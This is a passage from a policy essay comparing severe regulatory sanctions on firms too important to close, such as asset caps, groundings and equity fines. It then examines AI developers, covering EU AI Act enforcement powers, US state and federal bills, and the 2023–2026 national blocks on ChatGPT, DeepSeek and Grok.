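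It is hard to say how much the cap improved Wells Fargo. The bank hired thousands of people to oversee risk and spent years checking its procedures. The Federal Reserve lifted the cap in June 2025 after concluding that the bank had met the conditions (Federal Reserve, 2025), and ended the rest of the order the following March (Federal Reserve, 2026). But the bank also had a new chief executive and several other orders to satisfy, so the cap may not explain all the changes. Less than a year before the cap ended, the bank had to reach an agreement with another regulator over weak controls on money laundering.

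There is better evidence that other banks took notice. In October 2024, an analyst asked Citigroup's chief executive whether her bank was under a secret asset cap. Her first answer was vague, and Citigroup's shares had fallen 5 percent by the time she denied it. InvestmentNews' *Wells Fargo asset cap has hit bank hard* reports that many industry leaders had once worried more about guilty pleas, until several banks found the consequences manageable. Investors' fear suggests that a single use of a severe sanction made the threat believable, but it does not prove that banks behave better.

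### TD Bank's cap

Regulators used the sanction again in October 2024, when the American business of Canada's TD Bank pleaded guilty to money-laundering charges. TD paid more than $3 billion in penalties but kept its American charters. Twelve years earlier, officials had worried that HSBC might lose its charter if it pleaded guilty, and that this might set off a crisis. This time, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) had a severe alternative to revocation, and it limited the combined assets of TD's two American banks to $434 billion.

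The order improved on the earlier one. If the banks miss their deadlines, the OCC (2024) may make them shrink by up to 7 percent, or about $30 billion, so it can still escalate beyond the cap. Before the banks pay dividends, their boards must certify that the banks are spending enough on the reforms. An official can suspend the cap in unusual circumstances, according to Compliance Podcast Network's *TD Bank*, so the OCC would not have to improvise in another pandemic.

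But the cap covers less of the firm. TD Bank Group (2024) pointed out that it did not apply to TD's investment bank or its Canadian business, and executives said they could grow there. *For TD Bank, US is source of both profits and headaches* (Place, 2026) reported in August 2026 that profits were growing rapidly in the American division as well. A capped bank can still earn more by replacing low-yielding assets with better ones, so rising profits don't show that the cap costs the bank nothing. *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that TD also spent $561 million on its American money-laundering controls this year and expects to complete management's planned fixes in 2027.

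Both examples are banks, which report their assets to regulators every quarter. A growth limit is harder to enforce where nobody agrees on how to measure a firm's size. China's ban on new users for Didi was easy to check because regulators only had to see whether the app accepted registrations.

### Grounding the 737 MAX

Regulators can also stop a single product. The Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the aircraft within a day of the second crash, and European regulators followed. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) acted on March 13, after most of the world. It kept the MAX out of service for twenty months, which cost Boeing around $20 billion.

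The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX was a safety measure, not a punishment, but it took the plane out of service without closing the company. Boeing went on building other aircraft and maintaining those already flying. Airlines cancelled flights, and workers at suppliers lost their jobs. Spirit AeroSystems, which made the MAX's fuselage, announced 2,800 layoffs after Boeing decided to halt production.

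The FAA could ground the MAX partly because it was new. Airlines had only 387 of them but thousands of older 737s, and grounding those would have stopped much of the world's short-haul travel. The FAA's slowness suggests that a manufacturer's home regulator may find it harder to ground a plane than foreign regulators do, although the FAA said it was waiting for evidence linking the two crashes.

In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. The FAA briefly grounded that version and then capped Boeing's production of the MAX at 38 a month. The cap applied only to new planes, so existing ones could keep flying. Like the Wells Fargo cap in a slow year, it did little at first, because quality problems and a strike kept production below 38 for most of 2024. The FAA raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. When such a limit does restrain production, airlines wait longer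 for planes, and they cannot easily switch to Airbus, the only large rival, because it has a queue of several years.

Stopping sales of one product works best against a firm that sells several products. It would not work against Thames Water, because customers need the one thing it supplies.

### A fine paid in shares

In the 1981 article that described the deterrence trap, Coffee proposed the equity fine as an answer to overspill. A court would order the convicted company to issue new shares to a fund for victims of crime, and the fund would later sell them.

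Coffee (2022), in *Crime and the Corporation*, uses the example of a $20 billion company facing a $4 billion fine. Suppose the company has 800 million shares worth $25 each, and the court orders it to issue 200 million more to the fund. No money leaves the company, so it is still worth $20 billion, but each of its 1 billion shares is now worth $20. The fund's shares are worth $4 billion, and the original shareholders have lost the same amount.

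Unlike a cash fine of that size, the equity fine leaves the company's cash, workers and lenders alone. It also penalizes managers by reducing the value of their own shares and options. Coffee expected managers to fear losing their jobs in a takeover as well, because the fund would hold a large block of shares that a hostile bidder could buy.

An equity fine can exceed a firm's available cash but not its whole market value, so the $10 million company in Coffee's earlier example would still be in the deterrence trap. Coffee also suggests that a statute might limit the fine to, say, twice the gain from the crime. That would be too low for many white-collar crimes, because the chance of detecting them is probably under a quarter, according to Coffee's *Rehabilitating Corporate Criminal Liability*.

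Shareholders bear nearly all of the loss, and many of them may have bought their shares after the crime. Coffee replies that big investment funds now own most large companies and have the votes to replace bad managers. But he also says these funds hold so many companies that they gain little from watching any one of them, which weakens his reply.

No American court has imposed an equity fine. Scotland and Australia studied the idea, but Coffee thinks the United States is unlikely to adopt it. Regulators of most large firms may not need equity fines anyway. Coffee cites Garrett's finding that fines on public companies from 2001 to 2012 averaged 0.04 percent of their market value. Courts could have made those fines many times larger before the companies ran short of cash.

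### Making managers pay

Punishing managers causes little overspill, because a bank can usually replace its chief executive even if the bank itself is impossible to replace. In principle, a regulator can therefore punish managers however important the firm is. But their guilt is hard to prove because, as Coffee explains, senior executives can encourage crime through hints and sales targets without ordering it. Prosecutors charged only one Boeing employee over the MAX, a test pilot named Mark Forkner, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. *Ex-TD Bank employees sentenced in money-laundering scheme* (Ni, 2026) reports prison sentences for two former mid-level employees in the TD case.

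Since March 2016, Britain's Senior Managers Regime has required every bank to tell regulators in advance, in writing, which senior manager is responsible for each part of its business. If a breach occurs in a manager's area, the regulator can fine or ban that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it, without having to show that the manager ordered it or knew about it. Parliament had originally required managers to prove that they had taken such steps, but the government dropped this requirement before the regime began.

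Regulators have punished few people under it. In 2018, they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower, and he kept his job. In 2023, they fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over a computer migration that had locked many customers out of their accounts. TSB itself had paid £48.65 million in fines over the migration. A separate offence of recklessly causing a bank to fail carries up to seven years in prison, but nobody has faced trial for it.

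The small number of cases could mean that managers have become more careful, or that regulators still find the cases hard to win. In a 2020 survey by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, about 95 percent of firms said the regime had improved individual behaviour. This is weak evidence, because the firms were answering their own regulator. The regime's paperwork may matter more than its penalties, since managers who have signed to accept responsibility for a risk have reason to ask about it. In 2025, the Treasury proposed halving the regime's administrative burden.

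Coffee suggests a penalty that requires no individual culprit. A court could put a convicted company on probation and forbid it to give senior executives more than a modest amount of pay in shares. This would remove a reason to take legal risks. For example, the chief executive of the drug company Valeant received no extra shares if the three-year return to shareholders was below 15 percent, and three times as many at 45 percent as at 15. The loss would fall on the whole senior team, including people who knew nothing, and Coffee thinks this would encourage them to restrain reckless colleagues.

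Good executives might leave, though Coffee argues that much of their skill is useful only at their own firm. He worries more that companies would refuse the condition in a settlement and that prosecutors would lack the resources to insist on it. HSBC had already bargained down a similar term on bonuses.

### Putting someone else in charge

Outside control of a firm varies in strength. TD has a monitor, who checks its reforms and reports on them. Crown's special manager could overrule its directors, and special administration at Thames Water would go further by replacing that company's directors. In each case the service continues, and the owners lose some or all of their control over it.

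The largest example is the US government's takeover in September 2008 of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which owned or guaranteed about half of the country's mortgages. Borrowers could still get mortgages, but shareholders lost almost everything. Taxpayers put in about $190 billion, though the companies later paid back more than that. The takeover was a response to looming insolvency, not a punishment for breaking rules, but it shows that a government can take control away from the owners of a firm it could never close.

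It also shows how hard it is to give control back, since both companies were still under government control seventeen years later. A regulator that runs a firm becomes responsible for the firm's mistakes and has a reason to overlook them. It also needs people who understand the business, and most of them may already work for the firm. Outside control is therefore most credible when the regulator has a manager ready, as Victoria's casino regulator did.

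### Resolution plans

The tools above avoid closing the firm. Bank regulators have also tried to make failure itself tolerable through resolution plans, or "living wills", which set out how to wind down a bank while its vital functions continue. These plans are meant to convince owners, managers and lenders that they could lose the bank, not to punish them.

Suppose a bank has assets of $100 billion. It owes depositors $80 billion and holders of long-term bonds $12 billion, which leaves $8 billion for shareholders. It then loses $10 billion. Under the plan, the authorities cancel the old shares and convert the bonds into new shares over a weekend. The bank now has assets of $90 billion and owes $80 billion, so it can open on Monday with $10 billion of capital. The old shareholders lose everything, the bondholders lose $2 billion, and the depositors lose nothing.

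This works only if the bank has issued enough such bonds and can separate the parts that must survive. American regulators have used a mild limit on growth to enforce the planning. After Wells Fargo failed the review of its plan twice in one year, the Federal Reserve barred it from certain acquisitions and from creating international units. Levitt reports that the bank submitted a new version within months and won approval.

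Banks' borrowing costs partly show whether anyone believes the plans, because lenders who expect a government rescue accept lower interest. *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, by Antje Berndt, Darrell Duffie and Yichao Zhu, found that, at a similar risk of insolvency, large American banks paid substantially more to borrow after the 2008 crisis than before it. This implies that lenders thought a rescue much less likely. The estimate depends on a model of insolvency risk, but it suggests that planning can change beliefs before anyone uses a plan.

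The rescue of Credit Suisse in March 2023 damaged that belief. Depositors were rapidly withdrawing money from the Swiss bank. The authorities had a resolution plan ready, but they instead arranged the bank's sale to its rival UBS for 3 billion francs, with state guarantees and emergency loans. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said afterwards that the plan would have been legally possible but would have caused considerable economic damage. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, concluded later that year that the plan could have been carried out.

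The owners and some lenders still lost heavily. Shareholders received about 60 percent less than the last market price, and the regulator wiped out about 16 billion francs of special bonds. A Swiss court ruled in 2025 that the regulator had no legal basis for wiping out the bonds, and the regulator appealed. A bank's managers could hardly conclude from these losses that failure was safe. But officials had spent years preparing a sanction and then judged it too dangerous to use, as critics of the pyramid would have predicted. The sale also left Switzerland with one much larger bank, which would be even harder to replace.

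### Refusing entry

Regulators can keep a product off the market much more easily than they can remove it. Before approval, no customers rely on the product and no town depends on the factory. The law also usually requires the applicant to show that the product is safe, and the applicant loses money while the regulator decides. After approval, the regulator has to make the case for removal, often at a hearing, while sales continue.

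American drug regulation has examples of both withholding approval and withdrawing it. In 1960, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, could block the sedative thalidomide simply by withholding approval. She kept asking its maker for more evidence, and by the time the company gave up, doctors elsewhere had linked the drug to severe birth defects. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, went on sale in 2011. In 2019, a large trial found that it did not work. In 2020, the agency proposed withdrawing its approval, but did not do so until April 2023. Its maker contested the decision, and some doctors argued that their patients had no alternative.

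Refusal also does harm, but the harm is harder to see. People who would have benefited from a rejected drug may never know it, so they seldom complain, and a regulator may refuse too often as a result. The regulator must also decide when it knows least about how the product works in ordinary use, and it loses most of its power once it approves the product.

A regulator can keep some of its power to refuse entry by approving a product for a limited period or by requiring the firm to ask again before it expands. TD faces stricter approval for new products and branches, and Boeing needed permission to build more than 38 aircraft a month. Like refusing entry, these limits work because they withhold business that nobody yet depends on, but they can do nothing about harm from the firm's existing business.

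| Tool | Severity for those it targets | Overspill | Record of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on growth | Can be very high, but builds slowly and depends on demand | Low if rivals can take new customers | Wells Fargo, 2018–2025; TD Bank from 2024 |
| Stopping one product | Very high if the product is central to the firm | Moderate to high; falls on users and suppliers | 737 MAX, 2019–2020 |
| Limit on production | Low until the firm is able to produce more | Customers wait longer | 737 MAX from 2024 |
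| Equity fine | Up to the firm's whole market value | Low outside the shareholders | None in the United States |
| Senior-manager liability | High for the individual, low for the firm | Very low | Few cases in Britain, mostly small fines |
| Temporary outside control | High; owners lose control and sometimes their investment | Low if a capable manager is ready | Crown; Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac from 2008 |
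| Resolution plan | Total for shareholders, heavy for some lenders | Uncertain for a very large bank | Prepared for Credit Suisse but not used |
| Refusal of entry | High for a new product, none for existing business | Hidden; falls on people who would have benefited | Routine for medicines |

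## Severe sanctions available against AI developers

A regulator of banks, casinos or nursing homes can threaten to revoke a licence. Most AI developers have no licence to revoke, because in most countries anyone with enough money and computing power may train a model. The severe sanctions against them therefore mainly target a single model, which a regulator may be able to keep off the market, or the company's money.

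### The European Union's powers over models

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, which can perform many tasks and be built into many products. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the risk that a model helps someone carry out a large-scale attack. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, but developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

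The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, 2026) and postponed the duties on high-risk AI systems. But the final text (Council of the EU, 2026) does not change Articles 91, 92, 93 or 101, which contain the main powers over general-purpose models.

Suppose the AI Office suspects that a new model gives users dangerous help with making a pathogen, and that the developer's safety tests missed this. It would normally start by talking to the developer. The European Commission calls these compliance talks "a first tool of choice" and expected, if anything, to hold more of them once its powers began. Ayres and Braithwaite would also start with talks.

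If talking fails, *Article 91* lets the Commission request the developer's documents and any other information it needs to judge compliance. If that is not enough, or the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model under *Article 92* or have independent experts do so. The Commission set out the details this July in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Testers can ask for everything the developer's own employees can see, including the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logs that would record what the testers do.

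Article 93 contains the most severe measures. The Commission can request that a developer comply with its duties, or add safeguards if testing has raised a serious concern about systemic risk. It can also request that the developer restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

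Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent breaches. The same maximum applies to a developer that withholds information, refuses access to a model or ignores a requested measure. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1 percent for withholding information or access, but Article 101 contains no such cap. A lower cap would have let a developer with something to hide save money by refusing to be tested.

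The Commission imposes these fines itself, whereas ASIC had to ask a court for civil penalties. The Commission must first tell the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### If a developer refuses to withdraw its model

Under Article 93, the Commission can "request" that a developer withdraw a dangerous model, and it can fine the developer under Article 101 for refusing. The maximum fine is the same as for refusing to hand over a document. A developer that expected to earn more than 3 percent of its turnover by keeping the model on sale could therefore profit from refusing, unless the Commission fined it again for continuing to refuse. Article 101 does not specify whether the Commission could do so.

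The July regulation added a faster power, which lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. They require only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence points to a breach but has not been fully tested. In the pathogen example, the Commission would not have to finish its investigation first.

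The legal basis for this power looks less secure than the rest. None of the four articles mentions interim measures, and Article 101 does not list disobeying one as a ground for a fine. A developer could argue in court that the Commission had used a procedural regulation to give itself a power the legislature never granted.

The Digital Omnibus strengthened the AI Office's powers over AI systems, the products that developers build on models, such as a chatbot app. Where the same corporate group makes both the model and the system, the AI Office is now the only supervisor, with exceptions for areas such as policing and banking. It can inspect business premises in the EU, order a product off the market, and charge a company that disobeys up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that these powers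 have applied since 2 August.

The four articles on models contain no power to inspect premises or impose daily penalties. The AI Office could do both to a company that runs its own chatbot, but it may not be able to do either to a developer that only sells other businesses access to its model.

### The fines in proportion to revenue

Alphabet, which owns Google and develops the Gemini models, reported revenue of $402.8 billion for 2025, its latest full year. The largest fine under Article 101 would be

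3% × $402.8 billion = $12.1 billion.

The daily penalty for AI systems could reach about $55 million (5% × $402.8 billion ÷ 365). After about 220 days, the total would exceed the maximum fine under Article 101.

Alphabet earns most of its revenue from advertising, so a fine based on total turnover is large relative to its AI business. A company that sold only AI, with turnover of $20 billion, would face at most $600 million. The cap is €15 million for developers with turnover below €500 million, so one with turnover of €50 million could be fined up to 30 percent of its turnover.

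### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours. The state's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

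New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 and the legislature later amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It imposes similar duties but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. A new office within the Department of Financial Services, the agency that threatened Standard Chartered's licence, will oversee developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

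$1 million is 0.00025 percent of Alphabet's annual revenue ($1 million ÷ $402,800 million), or about 78 seconds of revenue. The $3 million penalty is 0.0007 percent. A developer could face several penalties at once, but even a hundred penalties of $3 million each would total less than 0.1 percent of Alphabet's annual revenue.

Neither law lets the state stop a release. If California learned that the model in the pathogen example was dangerous, the attorney general could sue the developer for hiding an incident or breaking its own framework, but the model could stay on sale. A developer that promises less in its framework also has fewer commitments it can be sued for breaking. Both laws define catastrophic risk as harm from a single incident, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out, so the definition excludes damage that builds up gradually.

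Lawmakers in both states had considered stronger sanctions. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Later amendments removed the ban and reduced the penalties. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and tougher bill, in 2024. Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes the states' later emphasis on transparency partly to the controversy over that bill. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around safety frameworks that developers implement and publish, which covers the base of the enforcement pyramid but little of its top.

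### Three bills in Congress

Three federal bills would let the government block the release of dangerous AI models, though none is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that each would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department and require evaluations of advanced models. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the original version in July 2026. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, that version includes a power to suspend a model's development or deployment. It would also have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure. Trahan's revision, which Obernolte has not formally backed, no longer overrides those laws. It sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations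 to check models.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Drug regulators use the same sanction, refusal of entry. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If so, federal officials already have some influence over releases, but no statute sets out what would happen to a developer that released a model without their consent.

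The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models both before the companies used them internally and before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI for the Commerce Department, make companies set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. This resembles the Federal Reserve's cap on Wells Fargo's assets. Capability is much harder to measure than assets, but the draft also allows limits on the inputs to development, and officials could count one of those inputs, computing power. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues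 think would let it ban fully automated AI research.

The Commerce Secretary would be able to issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Most of the other measures would not start for 18 months, a long time in a field where developers release new models several times a year.

### Britain and China

Britain has no licensing system for advanced models. Its AI Security Institute tests them with the developers' agreement and cannot order changes or stop a release. Some British regulators do have severe powers over certain AI products. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator Ofcom can fine an online service up to £18 million or 10 percent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, and ask a court to block access to it. The law covers some chatbots, such as those that search the web, but it deals with illegal content and harm to children, so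 a model that is dangerous in other ways could still comply.

China controls entry to the market. Since August 2023, a company offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The Cyberspace Administration, which stopped Didi from registering new users, can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend a service. If a company seriously breaks the personal data law, officials can fine it 50 million yuan or 5 percent of a year's turnover, fine the managers responsible, and have its business licence revoked. China's pyramid therefore has a company-level sanction at the top, although the most severe penalties depend on data offences rather than on how dangerous a model is.

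The table compares the regimes. The last column applies each maximum to Alphabet's revenue, but only as an illustration, because not all of that revenue would count under the British or Chinese law.

| Regime | Responses, mildest first | Missing | Largest fine | Share of Alphabet's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models | Talks; information request; evaluation; requested changes; fine; restriction, withdrawal or recall | Inspections, daily penalties, action against managers, closure | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 3% |
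| California, SB 53 | Published framework; incident reports; civil penalty | Official testing, power to stop a release | $1 million per violation | 0.00025% |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Published framework; incident reports; civil penalty | Official testing, power to stop a release | $3 million per repeat violation | 0.0007% |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Independent checks; blocking a model | Binding safety standards | Not law | – |
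| MONITOR Act (bill) | Independent checks; approval before release | Direct government testing | Not law | – |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Evaluators inside companies; safety standards; limits on growth; blocking a model | Most powers for the first 18 months | Not law | – |
| Britain | Voluntary testing; fines and blocking under online safety law | Any power over a model as such | 10% of qualifying revenue | Up to 10% |
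| China | Assessment before launch; warning; correction; suspension; loss of business licence for data offences | Closure for an unsafe model as such | 5% of turnover, for data offences | Up to 5% |

American states have the first two of the four legal gaps that affected ASIC, because they cannot stop a release and their fines are trivial for a large company. The EU has a wider range of measures and much larger fines.

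### Acting on a model and acting on a company

Withdrawing a model resembles grounding the Boeing 737 MAX. The developer keeps its staff, computers and other models, and customers may be able to switch to an older version or a rival. Withdrawal therefore does less collateral harm than closing the company, but it is still severe for a developer whose products all depend on one model, and it hurts other businesses that have built products on that model.

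A developer can replace a model much faster than Boeing can replace an aircraft. The developer might train the withdrawn model a little further and release it under a new name. A withdrawal order would therefore have to specify which modified versions it covers, or require the developer to show that it has fixed the fault before releasing a successor.

Withdrawing a model from the market also leaves its developer free to keep using it internally. This does little to reduce the risk that the model will help build more powerful successors without enough supervision, or that someone will steal its weights. The SAFE AI Act's coverage of internal use is significant for this reason. The EU's Article 93 allows the Commission to request safeguards, but restriction, withdrawal and recall all concern the model's availability on the market.

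Sanctions on the company are a better response when the people running it are at fault. Managers who hid bad test results for one model could do the same for the next. A regulator might then want to ban those managers, limit the company's growth or put someone else in charge, but under the AI Act's rules on models, the Commission's only sanction against the company itself is a fine. Closing the company would not necessarily remove its models, because the weights would be among its most valuable assets and a buyer could put the models back into service.

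### Why nobody can recall open weights

All of this depends on the developer still controlling the model. The weights of a hosted model stay on computers that the developer runs or rents, and users only send questions and receive answers, so the developer can cut off every user at once.

Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets anyone run the models on their own computers. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte and fits on an ordinary portable drive. A copy works as well as the original and never needs to contact the developer. Nobody has a full list of the copies, and people can alter theirs, for example by removing the safeguards.

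In 2023, Meta released the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers only. Within about a week, someone had posted them on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to take them down, but people who had already downloaded them kept their copies.

A regulator can still make an open model harder to get by telling the developer to stop distributing it, asking the main download sites to remove it, and stopping law-abiding businesses from offering it to customers. These steps would affect the many users who rely on convenient services, but not someone who has saved a copy and wants to misuse it. The Commission's power to request a recall also covers open models, but the developer cannot retrieve copies that others have downloaded. Incapacitation works reliably only before an open model's weights are published, so powers to test a model and block its release are far more valuable than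 powers to withdraw it.

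## Whether regulators would use severe sanctions on dominant AI developers

The European Commission can ask a developer to withdraw a dangerous model, and Congress may give American officials similar powers. Developers will take these powers seriously only if they expect officials to accept the consequences of using them. Those consequences depend mostly on how quickly customers could find another model and whether investors or governments would step in to protect the developer.

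### Customers who depend on one developer

Businesses usually use AI models by paying to send requests to the developer's computers. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40 percent of this spending, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. Closing any one of these developers would therefore disrupt many businesses at once.

But a model is much easier to replace than a water supply. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index reported that the gap between the best and tenth-best models on a popular ranking had shrunk from 11.9 to 5.4 percent in a year. Many companies already have accounts with several developers. For a simple task, such as summarising emails, changing supplier may take an afternoon.

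Even so, customers seldom switch. In a Menlo Ventures survey from mid-2025, only 11 percent of those building products on models had changed developer in the past year, while 66 percent had moved to a newer model from the same developer. Those who stayed may have been satisfied. But switching is harder for a company whose AI agents handle insurance claims, for example, because it has adapted its instructions and checks to one model and would have to test everything again.

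Rivals also need enough computing power to serve the closed developer's customers. If a developer with 40 percent of the market stopped overnight, the others would have to handle two-thirds more business (40 ÷ 60). Spending is only a rough guide to how much computing power customers use, but chips have often been scarce, so some customers might have no supplier for a while. A closure spread over several months would do much less damage.

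Because users depend on leading developers, regulators would find it hard to close one suddenly. They could more easily withdraw a single model with some notice, since users could switch to near-equal rivals. Public agencies can reduce their own dependence by using several suppliers. In June and July 2025, for example, the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

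### Investors and the stock market

A severe sanction could also frighten investors. In early 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $650 billion that year, much of it in data centres for AI. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of American economic growth in the first half of 2025, although he thought other industries would have grown more without the boom. Gita Gopinath, formerly of the International Monetary Fund, estimated that a crash on the scale of the dot-com collapse would cost American households $20 trillion.

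These figures cover the whole AI boom, and sanctioning one developer would not necessarily end it. The developer's customers would move to rivals, whose shares might rise. The danger is greater when other companies' plans depend on the sanctioned developer. In January 2026, Microsoft reported $625 billion in contracted future revenue, about 45 percent of it from OpenAI. If OpenAI could not pay, Microsoft would have to find other customers for about $280 billion of services.

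On 27 January 2025, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, lost almost $600 billion of its market value after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model, but no financial crisis followed. Much of the AI spending since then has relied on borrowing, so a similar fall could now do more harm. A finance ministry would probably object strongly to closing OpenAI but have little reason to object to pausing one model for two months.

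### Rival states and home governments

Governments that see AI as a contest with China have a further reason to spare their own developers. If American officials halted the best American model for six months, Chinese developers would have six months to catch up. The same rivalry makes it easier to act against a foreign developer, whose jobs and tax revenue are elsewhere. Several governments quickly banned DeepSeek's app from official devices in early 2025.

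A foreign regulator may still face opposition from the developer's home government. When American prosecutors were considering charges against HSBC, Britain's finance minister could do little more than write a letter. The United States has stronger means of retaliation. In February 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs against countries that imposed what he considered unfair fines on American technology companies, and that August he also threatened to restrict chip exports.

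The European Commission nevertheless fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business in September 2025, after a short delay during trade talks. In December, it fined Elon Musk's social network X €120 million. The US government responded by barring Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the EU's rules for online platforms, from entering the country. So the Commission will fine American companies despite these threats. But neither fine interrupted a service, so it is hard to tell from them whether the Commission would order a leading American model off the market.

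### Blocks on ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok

A regulator that oversees only a few large firms has little chance to build a reputation by acting against a smaller one first. AI regulators are not quite in that position, because many small companies also offer AI products. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked Replika, a companion chatbot from a small American company, and eight weeks later it acted against ChatGPT.

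Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, arguing among other things that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on it and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in response. It restored access four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data. Italy was a small part of OpenAI's market, but other European authorities were watching, so OpenAI had good reason to settle.

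In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied how Italy's block on ChatGPT affected programmers. Italian users' output on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered. They also found increased use of tools to bypass internet blocks. The harm was brief partly because hardly anyone had built a business on ChatGPT at the time, so the same order might do much more harm today.

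Italy's order against DeepSeek in January 2025 was harder to enforce. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but people who already had it could keep using it. DeepSeek cooperated more with South Korea's regulator and stopped offering new downloads there for about ten weeks while it changed its privacy practices, though existing users kept access.

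The third episode involved Grok, the chatbot that Musk's company xAI built into X. Around the start of 2026, users got it to produce sexualised images of real people, including children. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did so the next day. In Britain, Ofcom began investigating X after what it called "deeply concerning reports", according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

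| Action | Legal basis | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT | EU data protection law | Four weeks in 2023 | Access restored after changes; €15 million fine in 2024, which OpenAI contested |
| Italy, DeepSeek | EU data protection law | Open-ended when ordered in January 2025 | App left Italian app stores; company denied that the law applied |
| South Korea, DeepSeek | National privacy law | About ten weeks in 2025 | New downloads resumed after changes |
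| Indonesia, Grok | Rules for online platforms | About three weeks in 2026 | Access restored after promises of safeguards |
| Malaysia, Grok | Communications law | Under two weeks in 2026 | Access restored after promises of safeguards |
| Britain, X and Grok | Online Safety Act | Investigation opened in January 2026 | Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates in October |

These cases show that governments will interrupt a well-known AI service and that doing so can get a developer to negotiate within weeks. They provide less evidence about whether the developer then keeps its promises. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such images were still available on Grok.

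The blocks also had low overspill, because users could turn to other chatbots and none of the governments was acting against a domestic developer. All of them relied on laws about privacy or online content, where officials could point to identifiable victims. Governments would find it harder to win public support for withdrawing a popular model over test results suggesting that it might one day help someone build a weapon.

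### The AI Office's first cases

The EU's AI Office has started near the base of the pyramid. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, describes the office's approach before August 2026 as very cooperative. On 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, the office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk.

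*EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies. One set covered safety and the other copyright. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that the copyright requests especially targeted companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks or had not published summaries of their training data. The office was therefore escalating against firms that had not cooperated, as responsive regulation recommends.

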